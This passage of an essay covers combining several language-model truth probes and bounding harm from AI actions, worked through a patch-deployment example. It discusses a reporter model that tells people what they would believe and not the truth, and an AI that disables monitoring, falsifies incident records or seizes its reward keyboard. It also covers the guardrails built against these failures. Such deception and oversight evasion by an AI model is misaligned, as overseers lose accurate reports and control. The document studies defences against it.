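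Christiano and Burns broadly agreed on the odds. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would stay simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time after models pass human level, but he had no clear picture of why a model would have a simple representation of things humans don't understand. Burns gave a 75% to 80% probability to a related hypothesis, that models will represent the truth of claims about such things much as they now represent the truth of ordinary claims, or that developers could easily modify them to do so.

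Suppose A is the simplest candidate and the company gives it a weight of 0.8, with 0.1 each for B and C. The average is 0.85, or about 5.7 to 1. Deploying the patch requires at least 27 to 1, so the company should escalate.

Christiano had also helped set out the main reasons for doubt in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report written with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report imagines an AI guarding a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The three researchers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. They fear it will instead be a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Both would give the same answers unless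 a thief faked the video.

For a large enough predictor, the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator. The simulator has to contain a model of everything the person understands, but the complexity of that model is fixed, while the translator's complexity grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the predictor works in terms of fundamental physics, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies before it can count the people in a room. The authors concede that this example is unrealistic and could not be scaled up forever, though they think that translation may already be complex for existing models.

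They found a prior based on computing time more promising, because a translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already done. But there is a counterexample to the related idea of favouring reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's calculation. A thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it's clear that the person will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as it can would give the person's answer, whether or not it is true. So a prior in favour of probes on early layers would not reliably favour truth either.

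The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Several tried to detect a human simulator from its internals, for example by checking whether another model could use them to predict human behaviour. The Center's *ELK prize results* explains why this can fail. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, a scrambled version of the simulator with internals that are useless to another model can also be simpler and faster than the translator.

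These counterexamples show that a simplicity prior can fail, but not how often it will. The authors deliberately rejected any method if they could imagine one case where it failed, so Christiano could publish the counterexamples and still think the hopeful case more likely than not.

Simplicity may not favor truth over human opinion when the candidates are probes. Christiano's comparison counts the work of figuring out what a human would say, but if the language model has already done that work and stores the result as a direction, a probe only has to read it. Truth and human opinion are then each a single direction with 4,096 entries, so neither is simpler. Burns expected large models to represent both, and the probes that picked up Alice's opinions and the beliefs of a past era suggest that they do.

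A simple candidate could instead be one that comes naturally to the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for true-or-false labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. Training Llama 3 models on these labels worked as well as training on the datasets' own labels in three tests, including one on common misconceptions. But the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it could not discover, for instance, that somebody prefers poems about the sun. A popular false theory might also produce labels that predict each other well, so this measure would not always favour truth over human opinion.

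### Equal weights, stacking and logarithmic pooling

People who don't trust any prior can remove duplicates and give every remaining candidate the same weight. The average for the patch is then 0.617, and holding back is best. Equal weights are also a prior, but they have one advantage over Bayesian weights when no single candidate is correct.

Bayesian model averaging can become less accurate as data accumulate. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, shows this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle alone is one hypothesis about the class. An equal vote among the circles is always right, but Bayesian model averaging shifts its weight onto whichever circle fits the data best, even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%. The method assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data,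 and its weights reflect only uncertainty about which one did, until there are enough data to tell. This assumption is false if every truth probe mixes truth with something else.

Stacking drops the assumption and chooses the weights whose combined prediction does best on labels the candidates were not trained on. Yao and colleagues recommend choosing the weights that maximise the average log probability that the mixture gives to the correct answer.

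Suppose the company has labels for 100 disputed claims. On each claim, one of A and B gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. A is right on 60 claims and B on 40. The likelihood ratio in favor of A is 9²⁰, more than 10¹⁹ to 1, so Bayesian model averaging puts practically all the weight on A and gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer A favors in every dispute. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.625 and B a weight of 0.375, so the mixture gives A's answer a probability of 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6, which matches how often A was right.

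But stacking needs labels on disputed claims as much as the Bayesian method does. If the candidates give the same probabilities on every trusted label, so does any weighted mixture of them, and every set of weights gets the same score. The chosen weights then depend on where the search started or on a preference built into the software, which amounts to a hidden prior.

Logarithmic pooling changes what goes into the average. Instead of averaging the probabilities, it averages their log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. Here are both methods applied to the patch:

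| Weights on A, B and C | Average of probabilities | Logarithmic pool | Best action under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.617 | 0.671 | Hold back |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (moderate) | 0.665 | 0.748 | Hold back |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.907 | Escalate |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 (steep) | 0.932 | 0.944 | Deploy |

The choice of weights matters more here than the choice of pool, but averaging and logarithmic pooling differ much more when a candidate is extremely confident. If B returned 0.0001 instead of 0.10, the moderate average would fall from 0.665 to 0.635, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.748 to 0.266. A candidate that returns exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0, unless another returns exactly 1, in which case the pool is undefined. Logarithmic pooling is therefore risky with probes whose extreme probabilities are estimated from a few labels, as can happen after isotonic regression.

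The ordinary average is suitable when one candidate is right and nobody knows which. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense when the candidates are all noisy readings of the same feature. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used logarithmic pooling this way, training one probe at each layer of a model and averaging the log-odds with equal weights to predict whether a statement was true or an answer would contain an error. Across six models and four benchmarks, the averaged probes had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of 24 cases.

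They also tried fitting the weights with Fisher's discriminant, a classical method that gives more weight to layers that separate true from false and less to layers that repeat one another. On 18 of the 24 cases, the fitted weights changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 points on a scale of 100. The method has to estimate how every pair of layers varies together, and with few labels, errors in those estimates can lower the AUROC by more than the better weights raise it.

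That is good evidence for equal weights when the candidates' errors are mostly noise. It provides little evidence about A and B, because all the probes in HalluTracer learned from the same labels. If truth was mixed up with something else in those labels, every layer's probe could learn the same error, and averaging would preserve it.

### A test of averaging with hundreds of probes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested averages of probes on data in which something other than truth was prominent. They hoped that even if the most prominent direction did not represent truth, another would, and that a weighted sum could use it.

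Each ensemble contained 128 or 256 probes, which came from one of two sources. Some ensembles used directions drawn at random. Others used principal components, the directions along which the difference between the "true" and "false" versions of a statement varied most. The researchers then combined the probes' scores in two ways:

- *Consensus weights.* They added the probes one at a time and let each label the training examples. A probe that agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of them got a weight of 1, and any other probe got −1.
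- *Easy-task weights.* They measured each probe's AUROC on a simple labelled task, judging which of two numbers is larger. They subtracted 0.5, divided by 0.1 and made the weights proportional to the exponential of the result.

Consensus weights are all the same size, so they only set the probes' signs to stop them from cancelling out. If most of the probes detect the same wrong feature, the consensus will detect it too. Easy-task weights do reflect different amounts of trust. A probe with a perfect AUROC gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one at chance, so in an ensemble with 127 probes at chance, it would have about 54% of the total weight. But two probes that compare numbers equally well get equal weights, no matter how much they disagree about other things.

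The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B and school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a distracting feature to one solution at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods, including prompting and single probes, fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it was the most prominent of the three features in the model's activations.

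Averaging clearly succeeded only on LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the ensembles of principal components followed accuracy more than political leaning. Every other method that used no labels for the task itself, including the ensembles of random probes, followed political leaning more. Several directions together can therefore recover a feature that the single most prominent direction misses.

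The success did not carry over to a set of online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every ensemble tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. Only a prompting method, in which the model repeatedly relabelled its own examples, avoided this.

A further test, on Llama 3.1 70B, mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. This share would be 50% if the scores for mathematics and opinions had the same distribution, and ideally it would be close to 100%. No ensemble or other method without task labels reached 60%, which means their scores were about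 as extreme for the opinions as for the mathematics, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

The researchers also rescaled the probes so that each probe's scores had the same variance on the training data. Without this step, the few probes that happen to point in a high-variance direction can dominate a random ensemble. But rescaling made the ensembles worse on the problems with the professor's opinion, possibly because the size of a probe's scores carries information. A direction along which the activations hardly vary may contain mostly noise, and rescaling gives it as much weight as a prominent feature. Rescaling also can't replace calibration, because it uses no information about which statements are true.

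Canavan and colleagues conclude that their ensembles only partly solve the problem. The results may even overstate how well the fully unsupervised methods work, because the researchers used labels to choose those probes' signs.

### What an average hides

Suppose two candidates with equal weights give a claim probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The average is 0.5, just as it would be if both had given 0.5. The average is therefore the same whether the candidates' probabilities are nearly certain but contradictory or both indicate that the evidence is balanced.

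Mutual information tells these cases apart. It measures how much the company would expect to learn about the answer if someone told it which candidate was right. The calculation starts from entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The mutual information between the answer and the candidate is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the candidates' entropies. If two candidates give 0.99 and 0.01, their average of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and each candidate has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If both give 0.5, the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0.

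The figure shows whether investigating the candidates would help. At 0.92 bits, finding out which candidate is right would almost settle the claim. At 0 bits, it would not help, and the company would have to study the patch itself.

The loss table gives the same benefit in the company's own units. Under the moderate weights, the best single action for the patch has an expected loss of 6.65. If the company could first learn which candidate was right, it would deploy under A, hold back under B, and either hold back or escalate under C, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.4. The information is therefore worth up to 2.25 for this patch.

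But mutual information depends on the weights, so it can't be used to detect a bad prior. For the patch it is 0.49 bits under the moderate weights and 0.07 bits under the steep ones. The three candidates disagree just as much in both cases, but the steep weights give B's differing probability almost no influence. Anyone who reports an average should also report the separate probabilities and the weights.

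### Errors across many questions

For a single patch, the company can choose the best action from the average alone, provided the weights are right. Over many claims, it also has to know whether errors will occur together. Suppose one candidate gives 0.99 and the other 0.01 on each of 1,000 claims, and the same candidate is right throughout. The average is 0.5 for every claim. Someone who saw only the averages and treated the claims as independent would expect 500 errors, give or take 16. But if the company follows one candidate on all the claims, it will make either about 10 errors or about 990. The expected number is still 500, but a result near 500 is practically impossible.

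Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, describe the same problem with a coin. One forecaster believes that each toss lands heads with probability 2/3, independently of the others. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, so no test that scores one toss at a time can distinguish them. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3. The same happens with neural networks. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for uncertainty estimates, scored methods on groups of ten predictions and found clear differences that single predictions did not reveal.

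To make a joint prediction, the company first multiplies the probabilities of the individual answers under each candidate, assuming that the answers are independent given which candidate is right. It then takes the weighted average of these products. If it averaged first, it would be assuming that a different candidate could be right for each claim.

The order of these steps can affect which action is best. Wen, Osband and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films to a viewer whose tastes it doesn't know and wants the viewer to like at least one. If it picks two films that everybody likes fairly well, the viewer has a 0.62 probability of liking each, but there is a more than 10% chance that they like neither. If it picks two films that each appeal to only one type of viewer, the probability for each film falls to 0.5, but the viewer will almost certainly like one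 of them.

The company could face a similar choice if it had to patch a main server and a backup, and at least one had to keep working. If it picks two patches that A scores at 0.99 and B at 0.01, the chance that at least one is safe is only 0.51. If it picks one such patch and one with the scores reversed, the chance is 0.99. Every patch has the same average score of 0.5.

*Safe Probability* (2016) makes the general point that a probability distribution can be adequate for the prediction it was designed for and terrible for others. An average of probes may accurately estimate how often single claims are true but still be a poor guide to the total number of errors. That total matters whenever people use one average to decide many cases, for example as a guardrail on an AI's actions or as a reward in training.

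The company could avoid the risk of 990 errors by tossing a coin for each claim to decide which candidate to follow. It would then make about 500 errors whichever candidate was right. It would also lose the chance of making only 10, so tossing a coin makes sense only if a very large number of errors would be disproportionately harmful.

The company would do much better to check a few of the disputed claims. If the same candidate is right throughout, the first correct label shifts the odds between the two by a factor of 99. A second label favouring the same candidate brings the odds to 9,801 to 1, and the company can then rely on that candidate for the other 998 claims.

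## Acting on the most cautious plausible candidate

The quality of an average depends on its weights, which can't be determined from the trusted labels when the candidates agree on all of those labels. The worst-case rule needs no weights. For each action, the company finds the highest expected loss under any candidate. It then takes the action for which this loss is lowest.

| Action | Under A | Under B | Under C | Greatest loss |
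|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 5 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Hold back | 9.5 | 1 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Escalate | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The company should therefore escalate. This abstention follows from the loss table, so the company did not need a separate rule to abstain when its probes disagree. When escalation has a loss of 8, the company deploys a patch if every candidate gives "safe" a probability above 0.92, holds it back if every candidate gives a probability below 0.80, and escalates otherwise. If escalation had a loss of 9.6, holding this patch back would be the best choice, because its greatest loss is 9.5.

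Escalating, the cautious choice, has an expected loss of 8 whichever candidate is right. That is 1.35 more than the expected loss of holding back under the moderate weights, and 1.15 more than that of deploying under the steep ones.

### The lowest probability is not always the cautious one

The most cautious candidate depends on the action, because B is the worst case for deploying the patch and A is the worst case for holding it back. The rule therefore can't be shortened to "trust the probe with the lowest probability of truth". That would mean trusting B's 0.10 and holding the patch back, but if A is right, holding back has an expected loss of 9.5, which is more than the expected loss from escalating.

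The shortcut works when the loss from deploying an unsafe patch is so large that other errors hardly matter. If the company could only deploy or hold back, the greatest expected loss would be 90 for deploying and 9.5 for holding back, so both the shortcut and the full rule would lead it to hold back. The shortcut can fail badly when holding back is the worse error. Suppose attackers are already exploiting the bug, so that holding back a safe patch loses 100 and deploying an unsafe one loses 20. Trusting B would still lead the company to hold back, because under B the expected loss is 10 for holding back and 18 for deploying. But if A is right, holding back has an expected loss of 95, while deploying never has one above 18, so deploying is the cautious action.

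The wording of the claim matters too. For the claim "this patch contains a backdoor", the candidate that gives the lowest probability of truth is the least cautious one. The full rule avoids this problem because it compares losses.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is an old one in statistics. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, studied procedures that minimize the greatest expected loss over all possible states of the world. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave a version for people who cannot settle on one prior. Such a person keeps a set of priors, finds the lowest expected utility of each action over the set, and picks the action with the highest minimum. Treating each candidate as a prior over "safe" and "unsafe" gives the rule for the patch.

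A later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, relates this rule to a stricter one. It calls choosing one action over another "objectively rational" if the chosen action does at least as well under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good. Subjective rationality always ranks two actions, but objective rationality may not. For example, escalating is better than holding back under A and worse under B, so neither choice is objectively rational.

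The worst-case rule is not entirely free of weights, though. Suppose the company averaged with a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. The average would be 0.865, and escalation would be the best option, with an expected loss of 8. No other weights could make the best option's expected loss higher, since escalation always gives a loss of 8. The worst-case rule therefore leads to the same action as averaging with the least favorable weights. Those weights depend on the loss table and need not reflect how believable each candidate is.

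### From a committee to a bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want a guardrail that blocks an AI's proposed action if the probability of harm is above a threshold. Their system holds several theories of the world, each of which gives its own probability of harm, and it also takes into account how believable each theory is.

The argument starts with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one with the correct theory may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its figure will be at least as high as the correct member's. For the patch, A, B and C give probabilities of harm of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.20. The equal-weight average is 0.38, which is far too low if B is right,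 while the maximum of 0.90 is high enough whichever is right.

In practice, theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues give them Bayesian weights. Their first rule selects the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, then uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate.

| Candidate | Probability of harm | Moderate weight × harm | Steep weight × harm |
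|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0485 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

Under the moderate weights, B has the largest product, and the estimate is 0.90. Under the steep weights, A does, and the estimate is 0.05. Deploying has a lower expected loss than escalating only if the probability of harm is below 0.08, so the company would escalate in the first case and deploy in the second.

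The proof that this rule is safe assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, so the true theory eventually gets the largest weight. If the rule then selects another theory, that theory has a smaller weight than the true one but at least as large a product of weight and probability of harm. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high, so from that point on the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

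The first step works only if the theories predict different data, so it fails for truth probes that agree on all the trusted labels. Under the steep weights, the rule would always select A. If B were right, the estimate would be 0.05 when the true figure was 0.90.

### The plausible set

The second rule requires only that the true theory remain plausible, not that it have the largest weight. The company sorts the candidates from the largest weight to the smallest and keeps a running total. A candidate belongs to the plausible set if its own weight is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the running total up to and including it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any member of the set gives.

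With α = 0.1, all three candidates stay in under the moderate weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. B needs a weight of at least 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and has 0.3, while C needs 0.1 and has 0.2. The estimate is 0.90, so the company escalates. Under the steep weights, B needs 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 but has 0.02, so it drops out, as does C. Only A is left, so the company deploys.

The set always includes the top candidate, and it cannot grow very large. If the top candidate has a weight of 0.5 and α is 0.1, the set can have at most seven members, because each new member must increase the running total by at least a ninth.

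Near-duplicates can also remove a warning from the set. If B's weight of 0.3 were split among ten near-copies, each would have a weight of 0.03 but would need 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073 to stay in. All ten would drop out, and the warning would disappear because someone had trained more probes that gave it. The company should therefore merge copies before it forms the set.

### How small alpha has to be

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns is at least the true probability. If the true theory has a prior of 0.02 and the company accepts a 5% chance that it drops out of the set, α must be below 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

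The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which starts at 1/0.02 = 50. The reciprocal can jump as data arrive, but on average it never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to make money on. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising 20-fold, people could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it did. So the reciprocal has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 1,000, which is the same as the weight falling to 0.001. A candidate whose weight is at least α always qualifies for the set, because the running total never exceeds 1.

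This argument allows the source of the data to change over time and several theories to make the same predictions, so it suits truth probes much better than the first rule. There is also a version for changing data that multiplies weight by harm and divides by δ times the prior, but its bound is usually too loose to be useful. For the patch, the moderate weights would give a probability an upper limit of 0.27/0.001 = 270.

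An α of 0.001 is so cautious that it keeps all three candidates even under the steep weights, so the company has to escalate. To drop B under those weights, α must exceed about 0.02, and at a δ of 0.05 the guarantee would then cover only theories with a prior above 0.4. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, the number Burns was willing to consider, α would have to be below 0.00005 for the guarantee to cover them. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so in practice the company has to decide how improbable a candidate must be before ignoring it.

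The condition is easier to meet if the company already has labels that separate the candidates, because it can then treat the current weights as a new prior. If the true candidate's weight has risen from 0.02 to 0.5, α can be as high as 0.025.

None of this helps if the true theory is missing from the list. In the online post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, which introduced the work, one co-author conceded that obtaining trustworthy probabilities is the hard part. That probably requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge first. With truth probes, the bound, like a unanimous verdict, needs at least one candidate that tracks the truth, but for the bound that candidate must also be well calibrated.

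### A test with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn reward. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise. The simulated player is given the arms' features but has to infer the hidden list, so it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories and updates their weights after each pull.

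The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set at roughly the average reward they expected from the best arm. The arms with the highest rewards were therefore also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the machine exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. One used the average probability of harm, one used the weight-times-harm rule, and others used plausible sets with different values of α. For comparison, another used the true probability of harm, which would normally be unknown. Each guardrail blocked any pull whose estimate exceeded a limit, and the researchers tried several limits.

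- At low limits, the averaging guardrail prevented every explosion. At higher limits explosions were frequent, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- With α near 1, the plausible set contained few theories, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.
- With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, even at high limits, so there were few explosions and little reward. The weight-times-harm guardrail was about as restrictive.
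- At middling values of α, the plausible set performed much like the average. In some settings it had more explosions and less reward, and in others the reverse.

A high risk limit for each decision would be unsafe even with perfect knowledge. If every pull has a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion, the probability of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. People who set a limit for each decision should therefore calculate the total risk it allows over all the decisions they expect to make.

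A separate run measured how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for pulls with a true probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low, so the good overall record came from the less dangerous pulls. The company should likewise check its own rule separately on patches that turned out to be unsafe.

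The experiment gives little reason to prefer caution to averaging. However, the conditions were ideal for averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from exactly the prior that the player used. The argument for the worst-case rule depends on situations where the prior is wrong.

### What happens when the prior is wrong

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested such a situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making in which an agent averages as usual where there are good grounds for probabilities, but otherwise keeps a set of possibilities and judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set. When the set has only one member, the agent should behave exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed this for their implementation.

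Their main test used a slot machine with two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "safe" world these were the only payoffs, but in a "risky" world the better arm sometimes lost 1,000. The averaging agent assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which arm was better but took the worst case over whether the world was risky. The researchers measured regret, the expected gap between what an agent earned and what someone who knew the world could have earned.

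| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Averaging | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Averaging | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Averaging | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

With a correct prior, averaging was never worse in median regret, and in mostly safe worlds it did far better. With a badly wrong prior, its catastrophe rate was 16 times as high. Making the averaging agent explore by sampling from its beliefs barely helped, leaving the catastrophe rate at 0.645. The worst-case rule thus helps protect against a bad prior, and the last two rows show how much performance it gives up in exchange.

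A simpler test shows another drawback. One arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward rate of at least 0.4. It would have kept doing so even if the first arm had done better for a long time. That is sensible if an adversary controls the machine, but wasteful otherwise. The test is weak evidence against averaging, because the averaging agents that did worse had placed all their belief in one extreme case. As Aryal and colleagues point out, an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

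All these experiments use small, artificial problems in which the true world is on the list. They show how the rule behaves, but not how often it would be needed with real truth probes.

### "Harmful" and "recorded as harmful"

More data can never rule out one kind of wrong candidate. Suppose the company labels past patches from an incident log. Candidate T gives the probability that a patch causes no incident, and candidate R gives the probability that the log shows no incident. While the log is accurate, both fit the labels equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at the ratio of their priors. Bengio and colleagues make this point about "harm has occurred" and "harm is recorded as having occurred".

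If the log is wrong, the evidence can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose T starts with a weight of 0.05 and R with 0.95, and a patch causes an incident that the log does not record. If R gave the resulting log entry a probability of 0.95 and T gave it 0.05, T's weight drops to about 0.003. A second such error reduces it to about 0.00015, which removes T from the plausible set when α is 0.001.

The solution is to prevent the first failure. Suppose a new patch would switch off the monitoring and then cause an outage. The probability of harm is 0.01 under R and 0.90 under T. The weighted average is 0.05, low enough to deploy the patch. But both candidates are still in the plausible set, so the company uses 0.90 and escalates. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches 0, the probability that both theories stay in the set until the recording fails approaches 1. If the true theory counts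 tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could then block the first attempt and, for the same reason, every later one.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already described a similar case. An AI receives rewards that a person types on a keyboard. It may consider two models, one in which the reward is whatever gets typed and one in which the reward is the person's satisfaction. An averaging agent has a reason to seize the keyboard once to test which model is right. An agent that judges actions by the worst plausible model does not, because seizing the keyboard scores badly under the second model. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask readers to treat it with suspicion.

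### An agent that respects precedent

For their formal result, Cohen and Hutter define an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and adds them to a set, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. With β = 0.95, the steep weights would leave only A in the set, while the moderate weights would keep all three candidates.

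To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It defers if the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has listed that event as dangerous in advance. This result requires the agent's models to be rich enough to detect the event.

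For any event that has never happened, such as a certain kind of accident, the proof uses a pessimistic model that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then gives zero reward for ever. Past data cannot favour the true model over this one, because both have made the same predictions. If β is high enough, the pessimistic model stays in the set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

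The protection comes from taking seriously a model that almost nobody would believe. The same mechanism discourages harmless and even useful new events. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run in a complicated world, although the calculation is easy for a short list of probes.

### Can one absurd candidate block everything?

Suppose a candidate D agrees with A on every trusted label but gives every new patch a 0.01 probability of being safe. Without a plausible set, D would prevent the company from deploying anything. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and Bengio lists excessive caution first among the open problems in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

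Raising α excludes D if D's weight is small, but it also weakens the guarantee. Labelling a disputed patch is a better remedy. If D has a weight of 0.02 and gives a new patch only a 0.01 probability of being safe, labelling that patch safe reduces D's weight to about 0.0002, and even an α of 0.001 then excludes it.

Escalation can produce these labels. When a reviewer approves a patch and it proves safe, the result counts against every candidate that predicted harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks for help less often as it learns, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could also limit excessive caution in their guardrail. Until enough of these results accumulate, the veto has a limited cost. If A is right about 1,000 patches that it scores at 0.95, deploying them all has an expected loss of 5,000 and escalating them all costs 8,000, so the veto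 costs the company an extra 3,000.

Labels cannot rule out a candidate that predicts disaster only in situations that have never arisen, such as the first patch to the login system. Cohen and Hutter's proof depends on the same kind of model. People can exclude such a candidate by giving it a low prior, but that brings back the dispute over weights. No one has yet proved a useful limit on how many harmless actions this kind of guardrail would block.

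*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a simulated robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer forgets that there might be lava. Many reward functions would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free training maps, including ones that penalise lava heavily, just as many probes can pass the same checks. The robot therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, samples reward functions that fit this evidence, and takes the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

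On test maps with 5% lava, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the written reward literally, even when nothing in its sensors identified lava as such. It did less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted the terrain into the known types. The robot was looking for reward functions linear in its sensor readings, and sorting the terrain is not a linear step, so it was harder to find ones that matched the behaviour the designer's reward produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer about such cases.

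They also compared having the robot pick the worst reward function for the whole route with having it pick a new one at each step. Choosing at each step worked better, probably because a small sample may contain a reward function that penalises lava but none that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once. Choosing at each step is also more pessimistic than any single candidate. Suppose candidate A gives one patch a 0.99 probability of being safe and another patch 0.01, and candidate B gives the reverse. Under either candidate, the expected number of unsafe patches is 1. Taking the worst case for each patch separately gives 1.98.

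### When doing nothing also causes harm

A guardrail that only estimates the harm from acting treats inaction as safe. This is reasonable for a film recommendation, but not for a patch that closes a hole attackers are using. The loss table partly solves this problem because it assigns separate losses to holding back and escalating.

The rule leads to strange decisions if every action could turn out very badly. Suppose there is no time for a review, and both deploying an unsafe patch and holding back a safe one lose 100. The greatest expected loss is 90 for deploying (under B) and 95 for holding back (under A), so the rule favours deploying. If B's probability of "safe" fell from 0.10 to 0.04, the greatest expected loss from deploying would rise to 96, and the rule would favour holding back. C's probability of 0.80 would not affect either decision.

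If the company may choose at random, following the worst-case rule would mean tossing a fair coin and ignoring all three probes. The coin toss has an expected loss of 50 under every candidate, and no strategy has a lower maximum expected loss. By comparison, deploying has an expected loss of 33.5 under the moderate weights. When both errors are about equally serious, the company will probably do better with even rough weights than with none.

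The advice also depends on how the company measures its losses. Suppose it treats holding back as the normal state of affairs and counts every loss relative to that. It subtracts the loss from holding back from the figures for the other two actions, candidate by candidate:

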